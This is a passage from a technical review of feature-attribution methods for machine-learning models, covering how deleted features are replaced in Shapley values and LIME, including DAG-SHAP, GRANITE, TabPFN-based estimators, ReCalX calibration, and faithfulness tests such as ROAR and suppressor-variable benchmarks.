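Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that asymmetric values can undervalue causes. A cause always comes before its effects, so it never gets credit for what it contributes jointly with them. Their method, DAG-SHAP, assigns credit to the arrows of a causal diagram instead of the features.

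1. The analyst draws the diagram, with arrows between features and from features to the model's output.
2. Setting an arrow fixes the value that it passes on, and leaves all the other arrows alone. One can therefore set what $x_1$ passes to $x_2$ without setting what $x_1$ passes directly to the output.
3. DAG-SHAP adds the arrows in every order in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it, and averages how much each one changes the output.
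4. A feature's attribution is the sum over the arrows that leave it.

For the model $f=x_1$, the attributions depend on both the causal method and the direction of the arrow. The table gives the attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ when their correlation is 0.9 and both equal 1.

| Method | If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | If $x_2$ causes $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal replacement | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Conditional replacement | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
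| Causal Shapley values | 1 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 1 and 0 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| DAG-SHAP | 1 and 0 | 0.1 and 0.9 |

If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, the asymmetric method and DAG-SHAP give 90% of the credit to a feature that the model never uses. That is reasonable for explaining where the prediction ultimately came from, but it requires knowing which feature causes the other. We can't infer this from the data here, because both causal directions fit two correlated normal features equally well. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that studies rarely state these assumptions.

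DAG-SHAP differs from asymmetric values when features interact. Suppose the model multiplies two features that both average zero, the input is (1, 1), and the diagram has an arrow from $x_1$ to $x_2$ whose effect is negligible. The output rises from 0 to 1 only once both features are added. Asymmetric values always add $x_1$ first, so they give $x_2$ all the credit and $x_1$ none. DAG-SHAP allows three orders of the arrows and gives ⅓ to $x_1$ and ⅔ to $x_2$.

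That is an improvement for $x_1$, but ordinary Shapley values would give ½ and ½. An arrow with almost no effect still moves a sixth of the credit from one feature to the other, so an analyst who adds one just to be safe would change the explanation.

Sun and colleagues report smaller errors for DAG-SHAP than for the methods they compared it with. On an artificial dataset with a neural network, DAG-SHAP's mean absolute error was 6.84, compared with 19.80 for marginal replacement, 31.02 for conditional replacement and 78.92 for asymmetric values. On census data, it was 0.12, compared with 0.21 for causal Shapley values, the next best method.

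These errors measure the distance from a benchmark that Sun and colleagues built by splitting each cause into copies, one for each arrow, and computing asymmetric causal values for the copies. That procedure is very close to the definition of DAG-SHAP, so it is unsurprising that DAG-SHAP came closest. The experiment shows that the algorithm computes roughly what it should, but it can't show that this is the right way to divide the credit.

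### Regions where the two answers agree

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a decision tree to look for groups of records in which the choice of replacement makes little difference.

1. The analyst picks two explanations that differ in one respect, such as marginal or conditional replacement.
2. GRANITE computes both for a sample of records and adds up the differences.
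3. It tries splitting the records on each feature, for example into warm and cold days. Within each group, it recomputes both explanations with replacement values from that group only, and it keeps the split that reduces the disagreement most.
4. It splits the groups again in the same way until they are too small or the tree reaches a set depth. It then removes splits that achieved little.

Herbinger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that includes the terms $x_3+2x_4$. The value of $x_3$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and $x_4$ is normally distributed around $x_3$ with standard deviation 1. For a record with $x_4=1$, keeping only $x_4$ raises the expected output by 2 with marginal replacement and by 2.76 with conditional replacement, because a high $x_4$ also makes $x_3=1$ more likely. Among records with $x_3=1$, the two methods agree because $x_3$ is already known.

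But the value they agree on is 0, because the average of $x_4$ in that group is also 1. After the split, the explanation shows how a record differs from others in its group, which may not be what a user wants to know.

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, with three types of model. Splitting three levels deep left between 11% and 16% of the original disagreement between marginal and conditional replacement for the effects of single features on the prediction, and between 2% and 5% for overall feature importance. They measured this on records they hadn't used to choose the regions, so the agreement isn't just overfitting. They didn't measure it for Shapley values, which average over many more sets of features.

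The GRANITE paper acknowledges that its method works best when effects change abruptly, and that smooth changes may require many regions. The pair of normal features with a correlation of 0.9 is a hard case. Splitting the records at $x_2=0$ lowers the correlation only to 0.78 in each half. With four equal groups, the correlation is still 0.71 in the two outer groups.

### An audit with fraud analysts

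Most of this debate concerns what attributions mean in theory. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether the method of replacing deleted features makes a difference to people who use attributions. They compared eight methods in a study where 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases in total.

The cases came from five datasets on pregnancy risks, credit, home-equity loans, income and card fraud. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and could look up the features. Most cases also came with a chart of the four largest attributions and short sentences based on them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". All eight versions used the same screen design, and participants didn't know which one they were seeing. They decided whether the case was a risk, reported how confident they were, and rated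 the explanation as clear or confusing.

The results are odds ratios, adjusted for the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience. An odds ratio above 1 for clarity means that participants were more likely than average to call the explanation clear. The odds ratios for confidence and accuracy are relative to cases shown without an explanation.

| Replacement for deleted features | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
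|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| The feature's average | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Any value in a set range, equally likely | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Fully independent | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Values that would change the prediction | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Records with a chosen range of predictions | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

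Participants found fully independent replacement clearest, although it produces the least realistic inputs of the three versions that draw on real data. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that explanations that are true to the model may be easier to understand. The evidence is weak. Ordinary marginal replacement is just as true to the model in that sense, but it scored 1.18, slightly below conditional replacement's 1.23. The standard errors for these three versions are between 0.14 and 0.19, so chance could explain the differences.

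None of the eight versions clearly changed how accurate decisions were. The standard errors for accuracy range from 0.14 to 0.23, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Conditional replacement raised confidence the most, but its odds ratio for accuracy was almost exactly 1. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily.

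Participants didn't find explanations clearer or feel more confident when the explanations scored better on the usual automatic measures of quality. On one such measure, a deletion test, marginal, fully independent and conditional replacement all scored 0.16. Participants were less confident when an explanation concentrated on a few features, although this is supposed to make it easier to read.

The audit is also a limited test of conditional replacement, because participants saw only an approximation of it. To make all eight versions equally fast, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the attributions. The networks' top feature matched that of a slower, more careful calculation 80% of the time for marginal replacement and 82% for fully independent replacement, but only 63% for conditional replacement. Even the careful calculation relied on an estimate of which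 values were likely given the features kept.

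## Finding realistic replacement values

Conditional replacement can take values from past records that match the input on the kept features, but few records match when many features are kept. Ten features with four possible values each have about a million combinations, so a dataset of a few thousand records can't contain most of them. The analyst therefore has to estimate which values are likely given the kept features, for every subset that a mask can keep.

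### Drawing values for tables

For tables, one can draw $K$ sets of values for the deleted features and average the model's outputs:

$$v(S)\approx\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}f\bigl(x_S,x_{\bar S}^{(k)}\bigr)$$

Aas and colleagues proposed three ways to draw these values, called the Gaussian, copula and empirical estimators.

The Gaussian estimator assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, with averages $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ estimated from the training data. Given the features kept, the deleted features then have the average

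$$\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S)$$

where $\Sigma_{\bar SS}$ holds the covariances between deleted and kept features and $\Sigma_{SS}$ those among the kept ones. For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9, keeping $x_1=1$ means drawing $x_2$ from a normal distribution with an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44.

Many features, such as income, are too skewed to fit a normal distribution. The copula estimator first converts each value to its percentile in the training data, then to the standard normal value at that percentile, so an income at the 97.7th percentile becomes 2. It draws replacement values for the deleted features on this scale and converts them back to ordinary units.

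The empirical estimator assumes no particular distribution. It replaces the deleted values with values from real records, giving more weight to records that resemble the input on the kept features. Like LIME, it needs a neighbourhood width. A very large width weights all records equally, which gives marginal replacement, while a very small one makes the estimate depend on one or two records.

A later method grows a conditional inference tree for each subset of kept features. The tree splits the training records on those features, and the method draws the deleted values from the records in the leaf that the input falls into. Unlike the Gaussian and copula estimators, it can also handle categorical features such as occupation.

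A variational autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into a short random code and reconstructs the record from it. If it trains on records with randomly chosen features hidden, it learns to fill in any subset of missing features, so one network is enough for every mask.

The shapr package offers a wide range of these estimators. The more popular shap package mainly estimates marginal Shapley values (Aanes, 2026, *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement*). Two analysts can therefore report different "Shapley values" for the same prediction without either making a mistake.

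Sampling is expensive. Fourteen features have 16,384 masks, so 100 draws per mask require about 1.6 million model calls for a single prediction.

### Regression without sampling

The conditional value $v(S)$ is also the best guess of the model's output for someone who knows only the kept features:

$$v(S)=\arg\min_{c}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-c)^2\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

An analyst can train a regression to predict the model's output from the kept features alone. The training data are real records and the model's outputs for them, so the analyst needs no replacement values and never has to run the model on artificial inputs.

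One can train a separate regression for every subset of features, or a single regression for all subsets. The single regression receives zeros in place of the deleted features and the mask as extra input. Separate regressions tend to be more accurate, but their number doubles with each added feature.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), by Olsen and colleagues, tested the sampling and regression methods on simulated and real tabular data. It recommends the Gaussian estimator and related methods when the analyst can specify the data's distribution almost correctly. Regressions often take longer to train than sampling methods but then explain each prediction faster, so a bank that explains thousands of decisions a day might prefer regression, while a researcher with a few cases might prefer sampling. The study also found that the regression works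 best if it resembles the model being explained, such as a tree-based regression for a random forest.

A regression whose form doesn't match the model's can miss an effect completely. Suppose the model is $x_1^2$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9. If only $x_2$ is kept, the expected output is $0.81x_2^2+0.19$, but a linear regression on $x_2$ returns a flat line at 1. Aanes uses linear regressions because one processor core can fit about 65,000 of them within minutes. But they rely on a linearity assumption, which also causes trouble for LIME.

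### Tabular foundation models

A neural network is more flexible, but training one for each of thousands of subsets used to take too long. TabPFN avoids this training because it is a foundation model, a network trained in advance for use on many tasks. It learned from more than 100 million artificial tables. It takes a table of examples with known answers, along with new rows, and predicts the answers for the new rows in one pass.

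Olsen and Christensen (2026) extended the earlier comparison to TabPFN in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*. For each subset $S$, they gave TabPFN the kept columns of the training data and the outputs of the model being explained. TabPFN's prediction for a new record is the estimate of $v(S)$.

Olsen and Christensen first simulated eight normally distributed features so they could calculate the true conditional Shapley values. The model included nonlinear effects and interactions, and they explained 250 of its predictions. The Gaussian estimator and related estimators did best, as expected when their assumption holds. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods. When they replaced the normal distribution with the Burr distribution, the estimators that assume a fixed form of distribution became notably less accurate.

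On real data, the true Shapley values are unknown. Olsen and Christensen instead measured the squared difference between the model's prediction and the estimated $v(S)$, averaged over subsets and records. Even a perfect estimator can't reach zero on this measure, because $v(S)$ leaves out the information in the deleted features:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-\hat v)^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-v)^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(v-\hat v)^2\bigr]$$

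Only the last term is the estimator's error. The first term is the same for every estimator, so scores can be compared only within a dataset. The table gives scores for four of the five datasets. Its TabPFN scores come from the version that was also trained on real tables and averages eight predictions.

| Estimator | Abalone | Diabetes | Wine | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal replacement | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
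| Variational autoencoder | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Random forest for each subset | 1.259 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| TabPFN for each subset | 1.142 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

Marginal replacement does worst, but it estimates a different quantity. The difference is largest on the abalone data, where the average correlation between numerical features is 0.89.

TabPFN had the best score on the abalone and diabetes data. On the abalone data it took about 4 minutes, while the autoencoder took 12 hours, although TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the autoencoder on an ordinary one. On the diabetes data, where the model being explained was linear, TabPFN scored 0.125 in nearly 14 minutes and plain linear regressions scored 0.126 in two seconds, so TabPFN isn't worth the wait there.

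Olsen and Christensen conclude that TabPFN is only marginally worse than the best method when it isn't the best itself. That is fair for the Adult data, where TabPFN took three days instead of 35, but not for the wine data, where the model being explained was a random forest. On the wine data, TabPFN's score of 0.129 is nearly twice the 0.071 of the random forest regressions, and other versions of TabPFN scored as high as 0.145, no better than marginal replacement. TabPFN took half an hour and the random forest regressions over nine hours, but the time saved is of little use when the estimates are this inaccurate.

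Olsen and Christensen also tried marking the deleted features as missing in the records to be explained, instead of giving TabPFN a separate table for each subset. This worked badly. They suspect that the artificial tables TabPFN was trained on rarely had whole columns missing, and they propose training future versions on tables with missing columns.

### Disagreement between runs

Sampling also makes explanations vary between runs. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same explanation method five times on the same models and inputs. Most of their tests used marginal replacement, with replacement values taken from 100 background records.

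In one case, a neural network predicted with 94% confidence that a loan applicant was a bad risk. One run of the explanation method ranked the loan amount, existing credits and loan duration highest. Another ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest, so the applicant would get different reasons for the same refusal.

How often this happens depends on the data. With the same kind of network, the top feature differed between at least two of the five runs for 8.1% of applicants in a small German credit dataset, but for 67.7% of borrowers in a larger one. On the larger dataset, increasing the number of background records from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs of runs with different top-three features from 49% to 19%.

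A stable explanation can still be wrong. Summarising the training data with 100 cluster centres made the results much more repeatable, but it also changed what they measured. For a decision tree on the larger dataset, 89% of these explanations had a different top three features from a calculation that used all the training records, compared with 6% of explanations that used 100 random records.

Hwang and colleagues also compared conditional with marginal replacement for 79 patients in a diabetes dataset with eight features. They used conditional inference trees for the conditional values.

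| Neural network | Replacement | Patients whose top feature changed | Pairs of runs with the same top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | Conditional | 10.1% | 85.7% |
| FT-Transformer | Marginal | 13.9% | 73.8% |
| Multilayer perceptron | Conditional | 12.7% | 82.2% |
| Multilayer perceptron | Marginal | 16.5% | 80.1% |

The top feature changed for only three fewer patients per network with conditional replacement than with marginal replacement. Hwang and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning, because the conditional estimator used all 313 training records and 1,000 draws, whereas marginal replacement used a fresh sample of 100 records in each run.

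The settings could easily account for the result. In a separate test on the same dataset, marginal replacement with all 313 records gave the same top three features in practically every pair of runs. This is expected because eight features have only 256 masks, and a calculation that uses every mask and every record involves no random sampling.

### Realistic samples for LIME

Several variants of LIME keep its linear surrogate and change only the samples. *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanation* (Shi, Zhang and Fan, 2020) introduced one for images, MPS-LIME, which perturbs neighbouring superpixels together.

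1. It divides the image into superpixels and draws a graph that links those that touch.
2. It lists every single superpixel, every touching pair, and every group of three that all touch one another.
3. It turns each group into one perturbed image, queries the classifier and fits LIME's usual linear model.

An image with 50 superpixels has at most 336 such groups, so MPS-LIME needs fewer model calls than LIME usually does. On six photographs it took 91 to 155 seconds, compared with 224 to 265 for LIME. Its R² was between 0.89 and 0.99, and LIME's was between 0.35 and 0.74.

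These R² values are weak evidence of a better explanation. Each method's R² was probably measured on its own samples. If so, the methods were tested on different images, and MPS-LIME's were easier to fit because they differ less from one another. According to its published description, MPS-LIME keeps the chosen group and removes everything else, so its images are as unlike photographs as LEDSNA's.

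For tabular data, *MeLIME* (2020) argues that the samples should come from a distribution that resembles the training data, so that the surrogate doesn't learn from the model's extrapolations. One of its generators picks random training records near the input and adds a little noise to them, and another uses a variational autoencoder. *Which LIME should I trust?* also lists ALIME, which combines Gaussian sampling with a trained autoencoder. CVAE-LIME (2025) replaces LIME's sampling with a conditional variational autoencoder, which takes additional information as input when it generates a sample.

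*VAE-LIME* (2020) tested this approach on a model of a blast furnace, where the physical process links the measurements. Across 50 predictions, its linear surrogate had a clearly lower error than LIME's. Part of that improvement may arise because realistic samples vary in fewer directions than samples with independently drawn features, so the surrogate has less to fit.

LIME's coefficients can differ from conditional Shapley values even when its samples are realistic. Suppose the model is $f=x_1$ and the samples preserve a correlation of 0.9 between $x_1$ and $x_2$. A linear fit on both features still gives coefficients of 1 and 0, because $x_1$ fully determines the output. The conditional Shapley values at (1, 1) are 0.55 and 0.45. An analyst who wants to avoid impossible inputs without crediting features the model doesn't use may therefore prefer LIME with realistic samples.

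The disadvantage is that the coefficients are noisier if the model isn't exactly linear. A correlation of 0.9 makes their variance about 5.3 times as large as with independent samples, since $1/(1-0.9^2)\approx5.3$, and a correlation of 0.99 makes it about 50 times as large.

### Filling in images and text

A grey square over part of a photograph adds sharp edges and a flat colour that the photograph didn't contain, and a classifier may respond to those instead of the missing object. In 2019, Chang and colleagues proposed filling the deleted region with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. The model uses the remaining pixels to generate a plausible replacement, so a boat on a lake might be replaced with more water.

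But the generator can put back what the analyst wanted to remove. If the analyst deletes a bird's beak, the most plausible filling, given the rest of the bird, is another beak. The classifier's output then hardly changes, and the beak gets a score near zero even if the classifier depends on it.

Deleting one feature at a time with conditional replacement can give a low score to a feature the model relies on. Suppose the model is $f=x_1$, the input is (1, 1), and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. Deleting $x_1$ lowers the expected output from 1 to only 0.9, so $x_1$ gets a score of 0.1, although it is the only feature the model uses.

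For text, a masked language model such as BERT can supply the replacements. BERT learned to predict a hidden word from the words around it. To score a word, one hides it, takes BERT's probability for each possible replacement $w$, and averages the classifier's outputs with those probabilities:

$$\phi_i=f(x)-\sum_{w}p(w\mid x_{-i})\,f(x_{-i},w)$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$. Whenever BERT proposes the original word, the output stays the same. If BERT gives the original word a probability of 95%, only the remaining 5% can change the output, so the score can't exceed 0.05 however much the classifier relies on that word.

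*Double Trouble* (2021), by Pham and colleagues, compared replacing single words using BERT with simply deleting them. The replacements made the texts more realistic but the attributions worse. This result contradicts two 2020 papers, by Kim and colleagues and by Harbecke and Alt, which found that replacement worked better.

*Double Trouble* attributes the result partly to how little classifiers are affected by a missing word. Deleting one lowered their accuracy by only about one to four percentage points on film reviews, sentence pairs and reading-comprehension questions, so there was little unnaturalness for BERT's replacements to correct. On the long reading-comprehension texts, accuracy fell by 1.10 points with deletion and 0.24 points with BERT's replacements.

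That doesn't settle the question for LIME or SPEX, which delete many words at once. A classifier that tolerates one missing word may still behave oddly when half the words are gone. But BERT's task also becomes much harder then, because it has fewer remaining words to guess from.

### When the replacement model is wrong

Errors in the model that supplies the replacements also cause errors in a conditional attribution. In the example with $f=x_1$, the attribution of $x_2$ at (1, 1) is half the correlation. If the true correlation is 0.9 but the replacement model assumes 0.5, the attribution of $x_2$ falls from 0.45 to 0.25, although $f$ and the input are unchanged. This error can't be detected from the outputs of $f$.

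Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, measured such errors for global importance. In one simulation, two features were strongly linked at low values and less strongly at high ones. The estimator used a Gaussian copula, which assumes the link is equally strong at both ends. The estimator underestimated one feature's importance by 0.109 and overestimated the other's by 0.094, while its average errors for the unrelated features were at most 0.026.

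The confidence intervals also missed the true importance too often. They were meant to contain it 95% of the time, but did so only 80% and 88% of the time for the two linked features. This is less conclusive than the bias, because coverage was just 85% for one unrelated feature.

Gnasso also proves an upper bound on the bias, and this bound shrinks as the assumed form of dependence gets closer to the true one. The bound is hard to use in practice because calculating it requires the true distribution. But it shows that a small error in the replacement model can't cause an arbitrarily large error in the importance scores, as long as the model's output is bounded and the expected output changes smoothly with the distribution.

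Another problem with images and text is that the replacement model was usually trained on different data from the classifier. BERT was trained on general text, so the words it predicts may be unlikely in medical notes or legal contracts. A replacement can be natural English and still be unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

### Deleting correlated features together

Analysts can avoid estimating conditional distributions by treating correlated features as a single group. For example, they could group a patient's height, weight and body-mass index, then either keep all three values or replace all three with another patient's, so that the three never form an impossible combination.

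If the groups are independent, marginal and conditional replacement give identical results for every mask, because the kept groups carry no information about the deleted ones. In the example with $f=x_1$, grouping $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives the pair an attribution of 1 with either method. This avoids having to decide how much credit $x_2$ deserves, but the attribution no longer shows which of the two features the model uses.

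Grouping also saves time, because five groups have only 32 possible masks, no matter how many features they contain. LEMNA's fused lasso is a weaker form of grouping, because LEMNA still deletes the features separately.

Columns that represent a single categorical feature need to be grouped, even when the analyst isn't thinking about correlation. Models often represent occupation as several yes-or-no columns, one for each job. Replacing these columns separately could produce a person who is both a nurse and a pilot, or who has no occupation. Hwang and colleagues avoid this by replacing the occupation itself before converting it to columns.

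Choosing the groups is difficult. If $A$ and $B$ have a correlation of 0.7, and so do $B$ and $C$, then $A$ and $C$ may still be nearly uncorrelated. Grouping all three hides differences between $A$ and $C$, while any other grouping separates two correlated features. Gnasso recommends grouping features with correlations of about 0.9 or more. At that level, his 95% intervals contained the true importance only 73% and 68% of the time, even though the estimator assumed the right kind of distribution, and more data didn't help.

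### Calibrating the model on perturbed inputs

Another approach is to keep the unrealistic inputs and correct the model's confidence on them. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so predictions with a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that classifiers are often badly calibrated on perturbed inputs. If a classifier remains highly confident about a mostly blank image without good reason, that confidence still counts as evidence in the explanation.

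Their method, ReCalX, builds on temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the classifier's raw scores $z_k$ by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)}$$

With two classes and raw scores of 4 and 0, the classifier gives the first class a probability of 98% at $T=1$ and 88% at $T=2$. Changing $T$ never changes the order of the classes.

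Ordinary temperature scaling uses one $T$ for all inputs. ReCalX uses a different one depending on how much of the input is missing.

1. It divides the possible shares of deleted features, from 0 to 1, into equal ranges.
2. For each range, it creates perturbed copies of labelled examples. Decker and colleagues used 200 examples with ten copies each.
3. It finds the $T$ that makes the probabilities fit the true labels best within that range.
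4. When an explanation method queries the classifier, ReCalX applies the $T$ for the share of features that the mask deletes.

Decker and colleagues measured the calibration error of four ImageNet classifiers at each level of deletion, with deleted regions set to zero, and recorded the largest error.

| Classifier | No correction | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
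| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

A single temperature made the ViT classifier worse because the temperature was chosen for complete images. ReCalX also helped on tabular data, but sometimes only slightly. For one neural network on credit data, it reduced the largest error only from 0.083 to 0.077.

Better calibration doesn't guarantee better explanations, so Decker and colleagues tested the explanations separately. They ranked features by average Shapley value and retrained the model without the top ones. On electricity data, removing the top three features raised the model's loss by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and by 24% with the original ranking. This suggests that ReCalX finds features that matter for good predictions overall, but the experiment didn't test explanations of single predictions.

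For single predictions, ReCalX reduced the average change in attributions after tiny changes to the image. This held for all four classifiers with LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. For LIME on ViT, the average change fell from 1.50 to 1.16. Stable attributions can still be wrong, so this result supports ReCalX only indirectly.

Their theoretical guarantee for single predictions is also weak. With probability $1-\delta$, the average squared difference between the actual attributions and those of a perfectly calibrated model is at most

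$$2\,CE_{\max}+\sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}$$

where $CE_{\max}$ is the largest calibration error. For 95% certainty, the second term alone is 4.9. But Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the average squared difference can never exceed 4 anyway. At that level of certainty, the guarantee would hold for any classifier, however badly calibrated.

ReCalX's attributions also describe the classifier combined with a correction that depends on the mask, rather than the classifier as its users run it. The correction uses temperature scaling, which can only adjust confidence. If blanking out half of a photograph makes the classifier favour the wrong class, ReCalX can make it less confident but cannot change which class it favours.

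## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Claims that a method is more faithful than LIME or SHAP usually rest on a lower surrogate error or a better result in a deletion test. Both measures use their own perturbed inputs, so a method can do well simply because its perturbations resemble the test's. Benchmarks with known answers avoid this problem, but many measure something other than fidelity.

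### Surrogate error

A low surrogate error in one neighbourhood guarantees nothing about another. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* proves this with a no-free-lunch theorem, which uses the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate in the class $G$ can achieve over all inputs:

$$d(f,G)=\min_{g\in G}\ \max_{x}\ \ell(f,g,x)$$

Here $\ell$ is the surrogate's error at $x$. However accurate a surrogate is in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f,G)$. The proof takes the input where the surrogate's error is largest and samples evenly along the straight line from the explained input to that point.

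If a model scores risk as the squared difference between a patient's temperature and 37 °C, the risk runs from 0 to 4 between 35 and 39 °C. The line with the smallest maximum error over that range is flat at 2 and is never off by more than 2. For a patient at 37 °C, a local linear surrogate is flat at 0. It is off by at most 0.01 between 36.9 and 37.1 °C, but by 4 at 39 °C.

The theorem gives non-linear surrogates some support. A quadratic can match this model exactly, so $d=0$ and the theorem no longer guarantees a failure. But the interval classifier jumps from 1 to 0, and any continuous surrogate must have an error of at least ½ somewhere near the jump. Lines, quadratics and splines made of hinges therefore all have $d=½$, while a tree with two splits has $d=0$. In each case $d$ describes the best surrogate in the class, and one fitted to a few hundred nearby perturbations may be much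 worse far from the input.

Flexible surrogates have another advantage in this test, because adding terms or leaves can't raise the least-squares error on the samples used for fitting. HF-LIME's lower errors on new perturbations are more convincing, but they show only that the spline predicts the model's outputs well.

A surrogate can predict the model's output well and still give the wrong feature scores, especially when features are correlated. For example, if the model is again $f=x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, the surrogate $g=x_2$ has an R² of 0.8 on realistic samples, even though it attributes the output entirely to a feature the model never uses. Its R² falls to −1 when the features are sampled independently. It is therefore hard to tell from realistic samples which of two correlated features the model uses, but sampling the features independently brings back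 the problem of extrapolation.

Surrogate error and deletion tests can also disagree, as they did when LEMNA was compared with LIME.

### Deletion and retraining

A deletion test checks an explanation against the original model's outputs, but it has to replace the deleted features with other values. If two features are always equal in the data, the models $x_1$ and $11x_1-10x_2$ agree on every real record. At the input (1, 1), setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the first model's output by 1 and the second's by 11. This difference comes entirely from how the models extrapolate, because the new input (0, 1) never occurs in the data.

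The test also favours attributions that replace deleted values the same way it does. Suppose the model is $x_1+x_2$, the input is (10, 4), and the features' averages are 9 and 0. Attributions with a zero baseline are 10 and 4, so they rank $x_1$ first. Attributions relative to the averages are 1 and 4, so they rank $x_2$ first. The first ranking scores higher if the test replaces deleted values with zeros, and the second scores higher if it uses averages. A comparison of methods is more convincing if the same method scores best under several kinds of replacement.

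In the audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the zero baseline had the best deletion score but the lowest rating for clarity.

Retraining the model after deletion is meant to solve the off-distribution problem. Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced the best-known version, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), in 2019.

1. The analyst computes an attribution for every training and test input.
2. In each input, the analyst replaces the highest-ranked features with an uninformative value, such as the average.
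3. A new model trains on the altered data.
4. The analyst measures how much less accurate the new model is than the original.

The new model was trained on inputs with these features deleted, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the features held useful information. A steep fall supports the attribution.

But the new model can use redundant features that the original did not. Suppose the outcome is $2x_1+x_3$, where $x_1$ and $x_3$ are independent and have the same variance, and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. The original model uses only $x_1$ and $x_3$, so a correct ranking puts $x_1$ first. Deleting $x_1$ and retraining does not reduce accuracy, because the new model can use $x_2$. If a wrong ranking puts $x_3$ first, deleting $x_3$ and retraining loses a fifth of the explained variation, so ROAR scores the wrong ranking higher.

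The positions of the deleted features can also reveal the class. If an attribution method always selects the top left of the image for one class and the bottom right for the other, the new model can learn to predict the class from the location of the blanks.

ROAR therefore measures how much information about the outcome the deleted features add to the remaining ones. This is useful for choosing which measurements to collect, but it is mostly a property of the data, and the test never runs the original model on inputs with those features deleted. The retraining experiment that Decker and colleagues used to support ReCalX has the same weakness when features are redundant.

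### Suppressor variables

A known-answer benchmark uses artificial data whose designers know which features matter, but "matter" is hard to define. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) starts with a case with two sensors. The label $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first sensor records the label plus noise, $x_1=z+\eta$, and the second records only that noise, $x_2=\eta$.

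If the noise is standard normal, a classifier that uses $x_1$ alone is right 84% of the time, and one that uses $x_2$ alone does no better than guessing, at 50%. The difference $x_1-x_2$ equals the label exactly. The second sensor is therefore a suppressor variable, useful only for cancelling the noise in the first. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, describe a model that detects epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to correct for noise.

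Consider a record with $z=1$ and $\eta=-1.5$, so that $x_1=-0.5$, $x_2=-1.5$ and the model outputs 1.

| Explanation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of a linear surrogate | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley value, marginal replacement | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value, conditional replacement | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

Conditional replacement preserves the correlation between the sensors but still gives the suppressor, $x_2$, 73% of the credit. Knowing only $x_2$ leaves the expected output at zero, so $x_2$ gets no credit when it is added first. Knowing only $x_1$ makes the label −1 more likely and lowers the expected output to −0.46. Adding $x_2$ then raises it to 1. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, so $x_2$ gets half of that increase, or 0.73.

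Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a more general case, where the noise in the two sensors is correlated but not identical. LIME and both kinds of Shapley value give the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noise is correlated. Its weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature, so looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't reliably exclude it.

They also analysed a deletion test that sets a feature's weight to zero. According to their formulas, with a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, deleting the informative feature increases squared error by 1.02 and deleting the suppressor increases it by 0.25. An explanation that gave the suppressor no importance would therefore score worse on a deletion test.

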